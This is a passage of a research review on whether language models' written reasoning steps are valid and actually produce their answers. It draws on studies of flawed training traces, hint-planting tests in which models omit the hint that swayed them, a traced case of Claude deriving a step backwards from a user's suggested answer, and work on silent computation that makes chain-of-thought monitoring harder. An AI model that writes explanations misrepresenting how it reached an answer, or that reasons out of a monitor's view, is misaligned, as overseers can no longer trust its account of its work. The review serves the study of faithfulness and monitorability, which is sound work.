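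Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on mazes with the runs written in English. On unfamiliar mazes with long corridors, it found 99.3% of the paths after training on correct runs, 76.6% after training on swapped runs and 78.2% after training on none. When it was trained on correct runs, every correct path came with a valid run. On cave-like mazes, which differ more from the training set, the model did worse after training on correct runs than after training on none (53.4% against 61.5%), and only 33.7% of its correct paths came with valid runs. So a pretrained model can write reliable steps on problems fairly close to its training data, but perhaps not on problems much further from it.

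Rewarding only correct answers can make the steps worse. This training raised one of the smaller networks' accuracy on familiar mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with valid runs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another network, that share stayed near 98%. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that similar training on GSM8K made models' steps fit together better, but warns that this does not make the steps valid.

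Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested student models on questions about a text. Each model learned to name the type of question, pick out the relevant facts and then answer. The training answers were always correct, but the steps were either all correct or all incorrect.

| Test and student | No steps | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
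| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct steps led to better answers than training on incorrect ones in only four of the seven comparisons, and it didn't reliably teach the student models to write correct steps. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, both students trained on correct steps answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, but they named the right type of question only about 61% of the time and picked the right facts only 25% of the time. The steps matter less here than in mathematics, because a student can often read the answer straight from the text.

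The iGSM, maze and reading studies all have Subbarao Kambhampati as a co-author, so they are not fully independent of one another.

### Wrong steps in ordinary mathematics

Two other groups tested flawed training text in real mathematics. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions altered in various ways (*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*).

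| Training text | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps taken from other solutions | 44.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters far more than the content of each step. But their model already solved 84.8% of MATH500, so it didn't need to learn arithmetic from the training text. It seems mainly to have learned to write longer solutions that include checks and try alternatives. Wrong digits might do more harm to a student model meant to learn a calculation from the rewrites.

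The finding about wrong answers holds for other models too. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several models only on solutions with wrong answers, and on average these models improved 94.7% as much as they did with correct solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base improved even on the questions it had seen answered wrongly, from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions, so it evidently hadn't just memorised the wrong answers. A long solution with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of correct steps, so this training data is less flawed than it sounds.

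These results concern the students' answers, not the validity of their steps. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the steps, but in medicine. They trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's explanations of exam questions. Its accuracy, by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of its steps that a language-model judge marked as wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The judge marked only 17.3% of the stronger model's steps as wrong. Even on questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both before and after training, the share marked as wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A clinician who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source found the same pattern.

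Jiang and colleagues report that the effect does not extend to GSM8K and MATH. They argue that it arises when a short answer does little to constrain the explanation. A student can choose the right diagnosis and give a false reason for it, but a false step in algebra will more often make the answer wrong.

Invalid steps also occur in mathematics, however. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, cites a 2024 benchmark, ProcessBench, in which 51.8% of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with invalid steps. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the figure shows that a correct answer to a hard problem can be weak evidence that the steps are valid.

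### Harder problems need meaningful steps

One possible explanation for the results with swapped and corrupted text is that many of the problems were too easy to need written steps. The iGSM figures support this. At 5 operations, the network with no steps scored 98.2%, almost as high as the network with valid steps. At 20 operations, it scored 18.0%, while the network with valid steps scored 83.3%. Puduppully and colleagues link this to the view that a model needs written steps once a problem takes more successive calculations than the model can do internally before producing a token.

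They suggest that this may also explain why swapped steps worked on unfamiliar mazes. Those mazes had different layouts but all used the same grid size, whereas harder iGSM problems need longer chains of calculation. The experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues weakly supports the same idea. Training on wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered scores by 0.6 points on MATH500 and by 10 points on the harder AIME, but the AIME drop is only three problems.

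The reply is probably right for mathematics that calls for a tool, which often involves long calculations. But the steps a model needs can still be invalid. At 20 operations, the network depended heavily on its written steps, and 7.5% of its correct answers already came with invalid steps.

The iGSM percentages can't be applied directly to the SymPy student, which has 7 billion parameters, over 50 times as many as the iGSM network, and was trained on a great deal of mathematics before the rewrites. Qwen3-8B's valid runs on fairly familiar mazes suggest that such a model could do much better than the iGSM network. But ordinary mathematics allows many more kinds of error than iGSM, whose solutions follow one fixed format.

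### What a checker for rewritten mathematics would need

The iGSM checker has a list of the inputs each step should use. SymPy rewrites have no such list, and there is no tool trace when the student solves new problems, so a checker would have to start from the problem itself.

Checking the steps also requires knowing what each number stands for. In ordinary prose, both m = Q + w and m = A + w become "21 + 18 = 39", which hides the error. Students could learn to name each quantity as they use it, which would make the rewrites longer but much easier to check.

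SymPy could then check most of the algebra, such as whether 4x − 4 = 0 follows from the two circle equations. It couldn't check whether those equations describe the right circles. A student that forgot to add the small circle's radius could write x² + y² = 9 instead of 16 and solve that equation correctly. The SymPy student made this kind of mistake in the frog problem. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a verifier that leaves calculation errors to function calls and looks for other kinds of mistake. That seems a sensible division, but in iGSM all the recorded errors behind correct answers were of those other kinds, so the hardest part of the checking would remain.

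*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several faults that a check of the final answer misses. A model may find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. It may apply an operation without checking that it is allowed, or infer a general rule from a few cases. It may write a correct value, such as x = 1003, with no derivation. Substituting the value back into the equations would not expose this last fault, because the value is right. The checker would need to limit how much a single step can derive, or it would accept "Solving this system gives x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3."

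But it shouldn't require one particular route, or it would reject valid solutions such as the bakery one that adds the returned loaves first.

A practical start would be to generate problems from templates, such as circles with random radii and positions. The correct starting equations would then be known, and SymPy could check the steps derived from them. The test should include problems that need more steps than any in the training text, because the iGSM network's steps became unreliable on such problems.

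Templates won't cover most competition problems, so people or other models would still have to judge the set-up in those. The results should include the share of solutions that are valid throughout, because the share of valid steps can be much higher. Pandit and colleagues had experts grade olympiad solutions, and more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

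## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Every step of a written solution can be valid even if the model did not reach its answer that way. To test whether it did, researchers change the written steps, the question or the network's internal state and see what happens to the answer.

Most of the tests go back to two papers from 2023. Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed the written steps in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, while Turpin, Michael and colleagues changed the question in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

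### Changing the steps

The simplest test is to cut a solution short and make the model answer immediately. Suppose a student model finds the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 by writing out four divisions. A researcher keeps the first two, which leave remainders of 54 and 36, and deletes the rest. If the model still answers 18, it didn't need to write the last two divisions. This doesn't show that the model ignores those divisions when it does write them.

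Another test inserts an error and lets the model continue, as in the bakery example where 132 becomes 122. If the answer is still 74, the model may not have used the 122, or it may have corrected it. The next line often shows which happened. "200 − 122 = 68" suggests that the model didn't use the written number, while "in fact 93 + 39 = 132" is a correction.

The error also has to change the answer, and many errors would not. In the circle problem, a researcher could change x = 1 to x = 2 in the first case. A student that follows the text will then get y = ±√12 instead of ±√15. That still gives two centres and a total of six circles, so anyone who checked only the total would wrongly conclude that the student had ignored the edit.

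In a paraphrasing test, a second model rewords the steps without changing their content, and the first model answers from the new version. A drop in accuracy would mean that the first model had relied on something in the wording that a reader wouldn't notice. Lanham and colleagues found no such drop.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" shows that the effect of writing out the steps varied widely between subjects. The steps changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three of the paper's eight sets of multiple-choice questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. In further tests on addition problems, the steps made more difference on harder sums and less difference when the model was larger.

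### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A), then asked a new question. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points across 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

Those models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more complete, since Claude's averaged about 2,060 tokens when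 it left the hint out and 1,440 when it mentioned it.

A hint test can show that the text omits one particular cause of the answer, but not whether the rest of the text affected the answer. A model could mention every hint and still write algebra that it never used.

The frog problem shows what an omission might look like in mathematics. Suppose the question ended with "I got 270", when the right total is 260. To agree with that answer, a model would have to change one of the weights in the problem, perhaps by making the bird 40 pounds instead of 30. If the written steps didn't mention the 270, the change would look like a slip. The SymPy student made exactly this slip without any hint, so a reader could not tell from the text alone whether a model had slipped or followed the hint.

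### Inside the network: 36 + 59

The third approach is to trace the calculation inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They built a substitute for the network out of units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas, and mapped which features influence which others. They could then test the map by suppressing features in the real model and checking whether its output changed as expected.

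Researchers found that the model adds 36 + 59 by two main routes working in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

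When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This schoolbook method is valid and gives the right answer, but the researchers found no carrying in the routes they traced.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Its explanations imitate the ones people write. Its method of adding, which no text describes, developed during training because it helped predict the right digits.

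Other models don't seem to carry either. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring reflects its size, and its position around the coil repeats at regular intervals. They propose that the models add by rotation, as on a clock. On a dial with ten positions, 36 is 0.6 of a turn from the top and 59 is 0.9 of a turn:

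$$
0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 \text{ turns}, \qquad \text{which leaves the hand at } 0.5, \text{ or the digit } 5
$$

This gives the last digit without a carry, much like the second route in Claude.

Tracing can also expose steps that a model has worked out backwards. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and round down, in a prompt that included the user's own answer, 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The trace showed that Claude got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

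The error test could easily miss this. If someone changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, Claude would probably continue with 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the answer would appear to depend on the step as it should. The multiplication does depend on the 0.8, but the text doesn't show where the 0.8 really came from.

Tracing relies on a substitute network that doesn't capture everything in the real one, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each trace covers one output token, so a derivation of 1,000 tokens would need many traces.

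### Could textbook rewrites cause the same mismatch?

A student model trained on SymPy solutions rewritten as prose could well write steps that don't produce its answer, as Claude did when it said it had carried the one but had computed the sum another way. This is an inference, since no experiment on rewrites has shown it.

The rewrites teach the student to write textbook steps, but the training loss doesn't depend on how the student arrives at the numbers in them. In the first case of the circle problem, the text subtracts one equation from the other to get x = 1. Symmetry gives the same result, because the two small circles are the same size, with centres at x = 0 and x = 2, so any point equally far from both centres has x = 1. A student that learned this shorter route could have x = 1 available before it wrote the subtraction, but it would still write the subtraction because the training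 text does.

Huang and colleagues started with a student that already solved 82.4% of MATH500, so it must have had its own ways of calculating many of the results. They then adjusted only about 1% of its parameters, which seems more likely to have changed how the student writes than to have replaced those ways of calculating.

Work on other training text gives the inference some support. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares models before and after training on a stronger model's long solutions. The students copied the teacher's wordiness but not its tendency to write more when a problem needs it. The correlation between how much they wrote and how hard people find the problems fell from 0.53 before training to 0.34 afterwards. But this measures only length, and a student that writes too much or too little for a problem might still use everything it writes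 to reach the answer.

Jiang and colleagues cite a more relevant 2024 study by Wadhwa and colleagues. Small models improved on commonsense questions after training on a larger model's explanations, even when the researchers shuffled the words or kept only a few key ones. The models did best when the explanation came after the answer in the training text, where it could not have helped produce the answer.

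In the 36 + 59 case, Claude gave its answer first and explained it only when asked. A student trained on rewrites instead writes the steps before the answer, so each later step can use the results already in the text. Any mismatch between the written solution and the student's actual computation may then occur only within individual steps. For example, a student that writes "36 + 59 = 95" halfway through a solution may find the sum from its rough size and last digit, then use the 95 in the next line. That would hardly matter to most readers, since the solution isn't meant to explain the addition. It would matter much more if the student had the final answer before it began to write.

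### Calculations too long to do silently

For some problems, a model can't have the answer before it starts writing. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can use what the network computed at earlier ones, but information only moves up through the layers. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results when a calculation needs more successive stages than the layers allow.

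Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network's work into simple operations, each taking at most two numbers. Depth is the length of the longest chain in which every operation needs the result of the one before. Because a network may be laid out with more depth than it needs, they measure the shallowest arrangement of reasonable size that gives the same outputs. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain between two points that a person can read, which in an ordinary model are tokens.

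Depth is different from the amount of work. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but pairs can be added at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on, so the depth is only 10.

Nobody can easily find the shallowest arrangement for a real network, but any arrangement that works gives an upper limit. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate

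$$
\text{depth} \le 11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T
$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, and at the maximum length the limit is 11,662. Writing removes this limit. If the model writes 1,000 tokens and each depends on the last, the whole chain can be about 11.5 million operations long.

The best argument that students trained on rewrites will use what they write is that some calculations are too long to do without writing down steps. In Euclid's algorithm, each remainder comes from the two before it, so with large enough numbers, a student that follows the algorithm can't compute the last remainder until it has written some of the earlier ones. A long derivation may therefore be more faithful than a short one, where the student could have computed the answer without the written steps. The addition problems of Lanham and colleagues are consistent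 with this, and so are the iGSM experiments, where Puduppully and colleagues found that networks needed relevant steps for the longer problems but not for the shortest.

Training on readable prose may also help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a model's text is more likely to mean what it appears to mean if the model learned to write it by imitating human writing, and less likely if training rewarded the text only for being useful. Fine-tuning on readable prose is imitation, even though another model wrote the prose. They also cite experiments in which models had difficulty hiding their reasoning from a monitor while solving problems that required them to write it out.

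However, the argument has gaps. A long derivation doesn't always contain a long chain of dependent steps. The solution to the circle problem is about four times as long as one of its four cases, but its longest chain is barely longer. The cases don't depend on one another, so a network could in principle work on all four at once, although the prose has to take them in turn.

The limits are also very loose. Even for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the limit is 4,490, and nobody knows how much of that a network uses for a step such as solving 4x − 4 = 0, so the figures can't show that a particular derivation is too long to do silently.

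Finally, a model may need its written steps to reach the answer even if they don't accurately describe how it got there. It might use only three lines out of thirty and write the rest because it was trained to. The iGSM networks trained on partly shuffled steps took useful numbers from text that no reader could follow.

Training on rewrites won't change the limit. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a related measure that depends on a model's design and stays the same under ordinary fine-tuning. They find that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. But training can change how much work a model does silently within the limit. For example, the small network that learned four-digit multiplication ended up needing no written steps. A student that practises the same kind of derivation thousands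 of times might also learn to do some of it silently while still writing every line.

### Harder problems without written working

The range of problems that models can solve silently has grown quickly. For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

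In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), a group at OpenAI, link this ability to how well a model predicts ordinary text before any specialised training. The usual measure is perplexity, which comes from the same loss that fine-tuning lowers:

$$
\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}
$$

Here *L* is the total loss on a text and *T* is its number of tokens, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps. Some changes to the network's design also help.

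Certain designs raise the limit on silent calculation directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how it grows with the number of layers *L*, the number of tokens *T* and the width *D* of the network, the count of numbers it uses to represent each token:

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
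| Transformer that feeds its top layer back in place of written tokens, for C steps | C × L × (log T + log D) |

draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its state through the same layers several times. If so, its limit would be higher than that of an ordinary transformer with the same layers.

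These results weaken the argument from length without refuting it. Forty minutes is an estimate of how hard a problem is for people, who may spend most of that time looking for an idea, and the calculation that follows could be short. Some calculations must still be too deep for any fixed network to do without writing out steps, but a derivation now has to be longer before a reader can assume that a leading model needed to write it.

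The SymPy student is a much weaker model than Astra, with 7 billion parameters and an ordinary stack of layers, so it probably needs its written steps far more often. The trend matters more for anyone who repeats the experiment with a newer student.

### Tests on trained students

Huang and colleagues did not test whether their student model's answers depended on its written steps. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any student model trained on rewritten tool use.

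The nearest evidence comes from models trained on the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in words. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) examines three of them. In the ideal pattern, the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. All three models showed this pattern in half of the cases. Training on R1's solutions made models clearly more accurate than ordinary instruction training did, but the ideal pattern appeared in three cases for each kind of training. If training on SymPy rewrites has the same effect, we could not infer anything about causal faithfulness from a rise in accuracy.

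*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a test that would suit the SymPy student well. It compares models before and after training on R1's solutions, and reads from their middle layers which answer they already favour while they are still writing. To find out whether this early preference matters, the researchers remove it. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the network's state and *d* is the direction that stands for the favoured answer, with length 1, the new state is

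$$
h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d
$$

where *α* sets how much to remove. If the model then gives a different answer, the early preference had helped to produce it. One of the comparisons is less clean than it looks, because DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter student from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 and not from the general version that the researchers set beside it.

Some faithfulness scores don't test whether the written steps cause the answer. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) measures how much a student model's explanation helps another model predict the student's answer. Its student scored 36.2 points, close to the teacher's 38.7. But an explanation can help with this prediction even if it played no part in producing the answer, for instance if the student produced the answer first and then an explanation to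 fit it.

It may be possible to train a student to depend on its steps. *SCOTT* (2023) does this by adding examples in which the explanation leads to a different answer, which the student then has to give. For the bakery, such an example might contain 122 and end at 84. After this training, changing the explanations had more effect on the student's answers, and accuracy mostly held up. The drawback in mathematics is that a student that always follows its steps will also follow its own mistakes. Without this training, it might have ignored a miscopied number and got the right answer.

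Researchers could first test the SymPy student without any of this machinery, by changing one intermediate result in each of its correct solutions to new problems and checking whether the next line and the final answer change to match. The problems would need new numbers, because Qwen2.5-Math models can reproduce much of MATH500 from memory. Each edit would also have to imply a different final answer, which rules out counting problems like the one about the circles. Researchers would need to run the same test on the model before training and on a copy trained on ordinary worked solutions, to tell whether the rewrites made the student depend on its steps more, less or about as much as before.
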